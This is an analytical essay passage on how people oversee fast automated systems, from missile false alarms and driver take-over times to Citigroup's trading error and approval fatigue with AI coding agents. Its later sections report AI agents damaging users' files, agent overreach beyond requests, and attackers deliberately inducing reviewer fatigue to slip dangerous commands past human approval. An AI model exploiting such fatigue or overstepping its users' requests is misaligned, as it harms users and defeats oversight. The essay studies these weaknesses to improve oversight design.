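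Batch auctions remove the reward for being slightly faster, but they don't correct a wrong input that lasts for minutes. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash based its selling rate on the previous minute's trading volume, so auctions every tenth of a second wouldn't have changed its rule. They also wouldn't have given anyone time to check the false tariff headline.

### Releasing software in stages

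A staged release sends a change to a few machines first, and to the rest only if those keep working. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1 percent of them first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed.

Catching rare faults requires a larger first stage. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a trial on 1,000 machines misses it 37 percent of the time, but a trial on 5,000 misses it less than 1 percent of the time. Some faults also take hours to appear, and waiting that long delays protection when the update defends against attackers. Cloudflare builds a new list of bot traits every five minutes, so an hour's trial would leave most of its network twelve versions behind. A one-minute trial would probably have caught the oversized file of November 2025, because the software crashed when it tried to use the file.

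A staged release can fail if it covers only part of what the change affects. Cloudflare's engineers were introducing a database change gradually, but the bad files it produced still went to every machine. Running two versions side by side can also be dangerous, as Knight Capital found when one of its servers kept the old program.

### Missile alarms and a second kind of sensor

Waiting is most useful when it brings evidence from a source with different weaknesses. In the US missile warning system, satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars later detect the missile itself. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this an important cross-check. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which usually leaves time for the radars to confirm or contradict the satellites. A missile from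 a nearby submarine may leave only a few minutes.

Officers regularly dealt with possible warnings. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. More senior people joined only if the threat still seemed possible, which happened four times in 1979 and 1980. Nobody had ever called the last-stage conference, which would have included the president.

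| Date | What the warning system reported | Cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | Simulated attack data on the live display | Working satellites and radars detected nothing |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty chip in communications equipment | Sensors detected nothing, and command posts saw different numbers |
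| 26 September 1983 | Five US missiles, reported to Soviet officers | Sunlight on high clouds | Too few missiles for an attack; radar detected nothing |

In November 1979, officers at two command posts noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong and rejected the alarm in less than six minutes. These times come from a memo by the defense secretary, Harold Brown, which accompanies Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran the warning centre, processed the sensors' data and passed on the results, but the two posts also received some of the data directly. The sensors were right and the error arose in NORAD's computers, so a separate route for the data was as important as having two kinds of sensor.

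Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that tests could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) reports that NORAD moved software testing to a separate site, which should prevent a repeat whatever the exact cause.

Accounts differ about how far the military response went. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that ten fighters took off, and that the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had better information, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

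The alarm of June 1980 came from a test message. NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. At Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, an officer phoned NORAD and learned that it had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews still started their engines as a precaution. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the crews started their engines again.

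Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD made two simple fixes. It changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and added a display that let its staff see what it was sending, which they couldn't do before. Under most conditions, the officer at Strategic Air Command now also had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the bombers, which added a short delay but provided independent evidence.

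Robert Gates's memoir gives a second-hand account of one of these alarms. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, heard at 3 a.m. that missiles were coming and waited for confirmation before calling the president. One minute before he meant to call, he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980.

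Hart and Goldwater concluded that the US had not been close to nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. He points out that officers might have reacted more strongly during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. The second possibility is realistic, since a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles caused a US alert in March 1980. If such a launch had coincided with the November false alarm, satellites would have detected real missiles, which would have seemed to confirm the alarm.

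### Stanislav Petrov

In the 1983 alarm, the satellites were wrong, so a second route for their data wouldn't have helped. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the Soviet satellite warning centre, had to assess the alarm before ground radar could check it. He judged it to be false because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than the five missiles reported, and because he distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar would have detected real missiles some minutes later, and it showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

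Petrov's judgment was correct, and it took courage to contradict a computer system whose designers were proud that it made the assessment without people. But many accounts, including the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, probably claim too much when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. He couldn't launch anything, and the alarm went to his superiors automatically. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed it, and Soviet plans at the time probably required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before a launch. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the alarm.

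### When the delay does the harm

The car in the earlier lorry example needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If the lorry is 80 metres away, the car can wait 0.17 seconds before braking and still stop in time. If it waits half a second, it hits the lorry at 11 metres per second, and if it waits a full second, at 17. When Uber's test car crashed in Tempe, a deliberate pause took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash.

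Grid engineers delay some switches so that a short circuit doesn't cut off more customers than necessary. The switch nearest the fault opens first. Those further away typically wait a few tenths of a second longer and open only if the nearest one fails. But a steady fault current heats a cable in proportion to time, so waiting half a second instead of a tenth produces five times as much heat.

In missile defence, an interceptor launched too late can't reach its target, whereas firing at a false alarm may waste only the interceptor. A retaliatory nuclear launch can't be undone, so there is more reason to wait for better evidence, but there may not be time. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes how, on 3 October 1979, a radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom,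 a White House military aide, later said that the phone call about the warning made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

Competition can also make caution unprofitable. Suppose two trading firms race for an opportunity worth 100, and a firm that skips its checks loses an average of 20 from mistakes each time it wins. If both check, each wins half the time and makes 50 on average. If neither checks, each makes 40. If only one checks, it always loses the race and makes nothing, while the other makes 80. Each firm therefore makes more by skipping the checks, whatever the other does, even though both would make more if both checked. A rule that slows everyone solves this problem. This is one reason for US price bands to apply across all exchanges, since traders could otherwise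 move to an exchange that hadn't paused.

Waiting is better when an action can't be undone and independent evidence will arrive before the deadline. Acting at once is better when harm grows quickly and the action is easy to reverse, or when waiting would only bring more readings with the same bias.

Some systems can take a small, reversible step immediately and delay the irreversible one. Hart and Goldwater defended starting the bombers' engines as such a step, because the aircraft would have had only a few minutes to escape a real attack. But Soviet officers might have seen the American alert and responded with one of their own. When reporters asked about such a chain reaction, a US defense official didn't rule it out, saying "I hope they have as secure a system as we do," according to the National Security Archive.

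## How much can a person do in the time available?

Delaying an irreversible step helps only if somebody can use the extra time. The time budget is the time between the first sign of an error and the last moment at which anyone can correct it. A person can prevent the harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{choose}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

where $T$ is the time budget. It can be much longer than the time a decision takes to have an effect. An air conditioner with a biased thermometer starts cooling the room within seconds, but someone who notices an hour later can still put it right.

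Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres per second and doesn't react to a stationary lorry. The driver is watching the road. She takes 1 second to notice that the car isn't slowing down, 1 second to understand that it won't, half a second to choose between braking and steering, and half a second to press the pedal (all invented figures). The car then needs 75 metres to stop. If the lorry comes into view 225 metres away, she has 5 seconds before she must start braking. She needs only 3, so she stops with 60 metres to spare.

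If a bend hides the lorry until it is 105 metres away, the time budget is 1 second. She starts braking 15 metres from the lorry and hits it at nearly 27 metres per second. Even if her foot moved as soon as she decided to brake, she would be 1.5 seconds too late to avoid hitting it. An automatic brake with a delay of 0.3 seconds would stop the car 21 metres short of the lorry.

The time available starts at the first sign of an error, even if the alarm comes later. Uber's test car in Tempe detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but alerted its operator only about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

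### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's danger rating for a false MCAS activation depended on how pilots would respond to it. The NTSB lists four of the company's assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately trim away any extra force on the control column.
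- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they agreed with FAA guidance that manufacturers should assume a pilot takes "immediate action" to reduce such forces. In effect, Boeing assumed that pilots need almost no time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response.

The crews of the real flights had much more to understand. The false angle of attack also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. A stall warning normally calls for lowering the nose, but the real danger was that the nose was already going down. Boeing also expected crews to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS moved the stabiliser in separate bursts, which didn't look much like a runaway.

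On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the captain began to trim back about 12 seconds after the first movement started. On the Lion Air aeroplane's previous flight, the captain switched off the electric trim after several movements, switched it on again, saw the problem return almost at once, then switched it off and left it off. He learned from this which of the many symptoms mattered. The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed.

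The NTSB mainly criticizes the method. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had already reported that manufacturers had no way to estimate how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. By 2019 better methods probably existed, but certification still didn't require them. The NTSB also saw a resemblance to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a series of failure messages didn't help the crew identify blocked airspeed probes.

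### Taking back control of a car

Researchers have measured drivers' responses far more often than pilots'. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, a car drove itself until it asked the driver to take over or something dangerous happened, and the researchers timed how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button. The studies' 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

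The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they took longer partly because they could. In urgent situations the mean was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 when there was little urgency. Other conditions also made a large difference:

| Condition | Change in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
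| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 s longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual request | 1.41 s shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound and vibration come from five or fewer studies each, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The overall mean is probably optimistic, because people in an experiment expect something to happen and many have just practised taking over, whereas a driver on a real motorway may not have taken over in an emergency for years.

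Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also warn that individual drivers could be much slower than these averages, and that collisions come from the outliers. Suppose take-over times average 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 second and the long tail that is typical of reaction times (a log-normal distribution). About 3 percent of drivers would then need more than 5 seconds. Even if a designer allowed twice the average, a few drivers in every hundred would not have enough time.

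Martens and Zhang add that the studies measured how soon drivers took over rather than how well. A driver can have her hands back on the wheel before she knows what is around her. In 2017, Lu, Coster and de Winter showed people traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the scene from above. People placed the other cars more accurately the longer they watched, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel after 3 seconds may therefore steer around a lorry and into a car she hasn't seen.

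UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, allows more time. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must begin to stop by itself, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe fault. At 30 metres per second, the car has to drive safely for another 300 metres while it waits. The rule works for events the car can anticipate, such as a motorway exit or fading lane markings. If an obstacle appears suddenly, the car has to brake on its own. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review of 17 studies, which also concluded that 10 seconds seems adequate. Judging by the video experiment, 10 seconds is enough for a driver to see where the other cars are, but perhaps not how fast they are going.

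### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear safety analyses often assume that operators take no action in the first 30 minutes of an accident, though the time varies by country and kind of action. Operators may act sooner, but the analysis has to show that automatic equipment would keep the reactor safe if they didn't. This gives operators time to work out what has happened.

The rule protects against operators who do nothing, but not against mistaken actions. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water within about five minutes.

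An aeroplane with a faulty trim system can't fly safely for half an hour without crew action, so its designers can't give the crew that long to respond. They can still apply the same reasoning and avoid relying on a quick crew response, as the FAA did for the redesigned 737 MAX.

### When cases have to queue

A person who has plenty of time for one case may have far too little for a hundred. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per case can handle 120 an hour. If cases arrive at random and the time each one takes is also random, the average time from a case's arrival to its clearance is

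$$W = \frac{s}{1-\rho}$$

where $s$ is the average handling time and $\rho$ is the load, the share of the reviewer's capacity in use.

| Load | Cases per hour | Average time to clearance | Share that take over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 1 minute | 0.7% |
| 90% | 108 | 5 minutes | 37% |
| 99% | 119 | 50 minutes | 90% |
| 110% | 132 | Grows without limit | Nearly all, in time |

Increasing the load from 108 to 119 cases an hour adds only a tenth more work, but each case then takes ten times as long. At 132 an hour, the queue grows by 12 cases every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 96 cases are waiting and a new one has to wait 48 minutes. If each case must be finished within 5 minutes, a reviewer with a 90 percent load will finish more than a third of them late, even though she never makes a mistake and is idle for six minutes an hour.

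Reviewers' idle time keeps waits short, though managers may see it as waste. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, name "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one of the ways teams of AI agents can fail. A reviewer can also shorten the queue by spending 10 seconds on each case instead of 30, but she may then be too rushed to review the cases properly.

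### The San Francisco blackout

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently. They didn't on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. People filmed driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

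The taxis belonged to Waymo, whose software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests remote confirmation that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service.

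The company hasn't said how many requests there were or how many people were answering them, but invented numbers can illustrate how a backlog grows. Ten reviewers who take 30 seconds per request can answer 1,200 an hour, so they can easily handle an ordinary load of 600. If a power cut raises the load to 1,800, the backlog grows by 600 an hour. After one hour, a car that asks for help waits half an hour. Even if the power then comes back and the load returns to 600, clearing the backlog takes another hour.

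Adding staff to handle an average day wouldn't have helped much, because one cause led many cars to request help at the same moment. Waiting also made the problem worse, since a stopped taxi can block others. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, someone may have to free particular cars before others can move. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car as a separate case.

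Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. Its remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively and, as a result, should ask people less often. That seems reasonable if the cars handle dark signals well. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they often do, although Waymo doesn't say how many of them needed human help.

### Losing track of the machine

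A person who only watches an automated system may have time to act but be unable to, because she no longer knows what the system is doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it, the more the machine can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, so she is least prepared when she is most needed.

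In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with the help of a computer program, which then failed. People who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide afterwards than people who had worked by hand. Partial automation did less harm. Endsley and Kiris attributed these results to people taking in information passively when they only monitor a process.

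In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on automation and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as everything worked, but when the automation failed, people did worse and knew less about what was going on. The losses were greatest when the machine chose actions as well as analysing information. This supports letting machines gather and sort the evidence while people choose what to do, provided they have enough time.

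Airlines deal with the loss of skill partly by encouraging pilots to fly by hand occasionally and training them in how each automatic mode can fail. Flying by hand has little downside on a quiet flight. Keeping skills up through practice is harder for traders, who can't practise matching a machine's speed.

### Trusting the machine too much

People may also see that something is wrong and still leave the decision to the machine. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 percent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. In a simulated fire, students followed a robot away from the exits. Researchers call this tendency automation bias, and it can persist even when people have been warned about it. (Overreliance on AI is also one of the causes that officials named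 for the Minab strike.)

Laws often assume that human reviewers will resist the tendency to defer to software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee software used in areas such as bail and welfare. He concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Many of those decisions leave the reviewer far more time than a driver has to react, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

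Green also argues that such policies do harm, because they give officials false confidence in poor software and let them blame the reviewer when it fails. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public approves it. This seems fair, since an agency can measure a reviewer's effect. It could insert known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewer catches.

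### Approving what AI agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission before running many commands. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 percent of the commands were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

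The company ran a more informative experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers and, at some point in each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users, though knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But other evidence also points to fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Perplexity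 and Anthropic call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause it on purpose.

Many users stop reviewing altogether. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. Otherwise, they would have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

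Asking people less often can therefore make an agent safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this with a model in which every request tires the reviewer, so the safest number of requests is below the maximum. The model hasn't been tested on people, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17 percent of the dangerous ones in her first 50 requests and 5 percent after that. If she sees all 500 in random order, she catches an average of 0.6 dangerous actions. If software sends her only the 50 that look riskiest, and 8 of the dangerous actions are among them, she catches an average of 1.4.

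Neither result is good, and the improvement depends on the software. If only 3 of the 10 dangerous actions were among the 50, she would do better to see everything.

### Are people being pushed out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents tire their reviewers and also make them worse at reviewing. A user has to do her own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and results faster than she can read them, so she begins to approve them without looking. Because she does less of the work herself, she gradually loses the knowledge she would need to spot a mistake. Companies may also use people's reactions to train later models, so careless approval could reinforce mistakes in those models.

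As a remedy, they propose deliberate pauses at important points, interfaces that help users recover their understanding, and rotating reviewers before they tire. The approval studies and older research on automation support the early steps of the argument well. The long-term loss of skill among people who use agents is less certain, because agents are new and much of the evidence comes from self-reports and studies of other AI tools.

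Developers' practice only partly fits this picture. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before starting an agent, worked out a plan with it, watched it run and checked the result. Some of their oversight had therefore moved to an earlier stage, when they did not have to keep up with the agent. But they also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it passed its tests. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding could make both wrong.

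*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a later study of software practitioners, likewise found that people supervised agents before, during and after a task, and that how closely they did so depended on risk, trust and time pressure. Time pressure is worrying because it can reduce checking without reducing the danger.

### When review helps

People catch more when they review a few decisions that matter. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. They also see the plan before the work starts, so they can take as long as they want to review it.

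Having people approve individual actions can help too. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed each action stopped 60 percent of those that went beyond what the user had asked for, though the 40 percent they let through is a lot. Among the first 94 participants, this group blocked about 25 percentage points more overreach than people who had written rules in advance, but only 16 people were in the group with rules, and the true difference could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

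It is unclear why these participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The tasks and the people were different. One possible reason is that this experiment used seven overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so a reviewer may be worst at catching errors from the most reliable machines.

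Reliable machines also leave less for a reviewer to correct. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors but also overrules 2 percent of the correct decisions. She fixes 30 errors and adds 19, so review helps slightly. If only 5 decisions are wrong, she fixes 3 and adds about 20. Review is then worthwhile only if a missed error does much more harm than a needless refusal. That is often true of an agent's commands, because refusing a safe one wastes a minute while approving a dangerous one may delete a database, but it is less often true of an emergency brake.

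For this reason, Microsoft thinks agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, as reported in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Similarly, if Anthropic's automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

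Even a rested reviewer with one request and no deadline can judge only what the request shows her. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 31 reports of damaged files in which the user had approved a request that didn't show what it would do. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

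## What should people be shown, and when?

The contents of setup.py would help a user decide whether to approve the file, but only if she sees them before it runs and has time to read them. People can set limits before a system acts, interrupt it while it acts, or examine its decisions afterwards, and they need different information for each. One mistaken order at Citigroup exposed weaknesses in the bank's limits, warnings and monitoring.

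### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. These details come from each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024).

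The trader wanted to offset part of a client's trade by selling a basket, a group of shares that together follow an index. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets wasn't working, so the trader used the bank's order system directly. The system accepted either the basket's value in dollars or the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit cost roughly $7,700, so the basket was more than 7,600 times too large.

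The trader did check the size, in a field that multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. But the price feed was down, and the system had used −1 as the price instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader looked only at this one.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings in a single list. Of these, 65 were for hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were for soft blocks, which a trader can. Only 18 lines were visible at a time, so reading the whole list would have taken 40 screens. The trader overrode every soft warning with one click, without scrolling down.

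The most useful warning, at the bottom of the list, applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. Because of the missing price, it showed only that the value "cannot be found". The missing price had therefore undermined both the trader's own check and the size warning, which makes this a common-cause failure. A final box showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

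| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled some | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected some, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended some after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing stopped the rest until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

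The hard blocks stopped only individual orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares, so hundreds of smaller orders got through. Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the basket as a whole. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have cancelled the entire basket.

The bank's trading program began selling at 08:56:40 and was due to spread the sales over the rest of the day. Within five minutes, an index of European shares was down just over 4 percent. At 09:07 the trader opened a different screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. It showed a position of minus $800 million instead of the expected plus $1,075 million. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

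### Before the system acts

People can set limits in advance on what a system may do without further approval. Nobody could have read 349 orders in the few seconds before selling began, but someone could have taken a week beforehand to set a maximum basket size for the London desk. People can also approve which inputs a system may use and when it must stop.

To choose a limit well, the person approving it needs to see how it would have affected past decisions. Suppose a desk sent 10,000 genuine baskets last year. The numbers of baskets stopped are invented, and the last column is calculated.

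| Hard limit | Genuine baskets stopped in the year | Errors it catches in a $58 million order |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 0 | At least 69 times too large |
| $1 billion | 5 | At least 17 times too large |
| $500 million | 40 | At least 9 times too large |

Eleven days after the mistaken order, Citigroup gave its London desk a limit of $4 billion. That would stop a repeat, but a $58 million order typed with one extra zero would become $580 million and still pass. A limit of $500 million would catch that error, but it would interrupt the desk a little less than once a week.

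A limit can be tighter without causing more interruptions if it compares the order with something else, such as the number of shares that normally trade in a day. The London desk already had a hard limit for some kinds of order, set at 95 percent of that number. According to the FCA, this limit would have cancelled every order in the basket if it had applied to them. But it depends on knowing the normal daily volume, so someone has to decide what happens when that number is missing.

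Rules about inputs can be very simple. A rule that blocks orders with missing prices would have stopped Citigroup's basket at the first screen. A rule for a car's radar might set the oldest reading the car may use and what it should do when readings stop. A stopping rule should also name who may halt the system and how, which Knight Capital hadn't settled before its router went out of control.

Simulations give better evidence for such rules if they include wrong and missing inputs and cover the whole chain of systems. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. If testers had sent an oversized basket from a trader's screen to a simulated exchange, they would probably have found that London had no limit on it.

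The person approving the rules also needs to know what the tests and data leave out. A report that 98 percent of 5,000 target records are up to date means that 100 are not, and a commander deciding how fast to work through the list needs to know which ones.

Limits can also go out of date. Citigroup's trading system suspended an order if the share's price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order was placed. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised that percentage from 5 to 15. Nobody had reviewed the change by the time of the mistaken order more than two years later, when the control suspended only 8 of the 284 orders it was monitoring. The bank then reviewed the limit and put it back to 5 percent. If the change had carried an expiry date, the old limit would have returned automatically unless somebody renewed the new one.

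Approving rules in advance works less well when nobody can list what might go wrong. It is easier to set a limit on dollars or braking force than to write a rule that anticipates how an agent might misunderstand what its user wanted. In the small experiment on AI agents in the previous section, people who wrote rules beforehand blocked less overreach than people who reviewed each action.

### While the system acts

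If a display shows only "46 metres", it looks the same whether the radar took the reading a tenth of a second ago or froze ten minutes ago. The person watching also needs the reading's age and source. Showing the age of every input would give her too many numbers to follow, so a designer can work out a safe maximum age for each input and highlight only those that exceed it.

When two sources disagree, people should see both values. On Lion Air flight 610, the two angle-of-attack sensors once read 18 and −3 degrees, and their average, 7.5, would have looked ordinary. Boeing had designed an alert for such disagreements, but a software error meant it worked only on aeroplanes with an optional angle display, which this one didn't have.

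She also needs to see what the system will do next and how long she has to change it. Citigroup's final box showed the size of the sale but no figure to compare it with. The trader noticed the mistake only on a screen where the number could be checked against an expected one. If the box had shown the basket as a multiple of the desk's usual order, the trader might have noticed more than ten minutes earlier.

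The time left should run to the last moment when stopping would still work, so it must allow for how long stopping takes. The trader took about three and a half minutes to go from first suspecting a problem to successfully cancelling. At the average rate, the bank sold about $350 million of shares in that time. A cancel button on the screen where the trader noticed the problem might have saved much of that time.

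### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Many designers hope that people will catch more mistakes if a machine shows its reasoning, a practice researchers call transparency. In a widely used scheme by Jessie Chen and colleagues, the first level covers the machine's goals and proposed actions. The second adds the reasoning behind them, and the third adds the predicted outcomes and how uncertain they are.

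In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants send unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a program recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. With more transparency, people performed better and trusted the program more, and neither their workload nor response time increased.

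The experiment's conditions favored transparency because people could check the program's reasons against information from other sources. Someone who gets all her information from the same wrong record as the program can't do this. Suppose a program shows that it marked a building as a military target because a database lists it as a base. That explanation can be accurate even if the building is a school. Knowing the age of the record would help her more than knowing the program's reasoning.

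A later experiment used a similar task with 131 students, who had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice. The advice was right 75 percent of the time. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), the students were more accurate and faster with high transparency than with low, and found the work less demanding.

People can make more accurate decisions without catching more of a program's errors. Suppose a program gives 75 pieces of good advice and 25 of bad, and a person accepts 90 percent of the good and rejects 60 percent of the bad. She makes about 83 correct decisions. If an explanation persuades her to accept 98 percent of the good advice and changes nothing else, she makes about 89, but she still follows the same 10 pieces of bad advice.

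Something like this has happened in experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes two earlier studies in which transparency helped people accept good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice. In a third, people with more transparency rejected less of the bad advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency helped people reject bad advice when they knew the program was less reliable, but not when they knew it was very reliable. The researchers suspect that people didn't look closely at explanations from a program they expected to be right. This is a problem for fast systems, because most have to be very reliable before anyone will use them.

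Showing people the machine's confidence has had mixed results. In the experiment with 131 students, about half also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each piece of advice. This made no overall difference. When the program was less confident, students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. In a 2006 study of pilots flying in icy conditions, those who saw the system's changing confidence were less likely to rely on it too much, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

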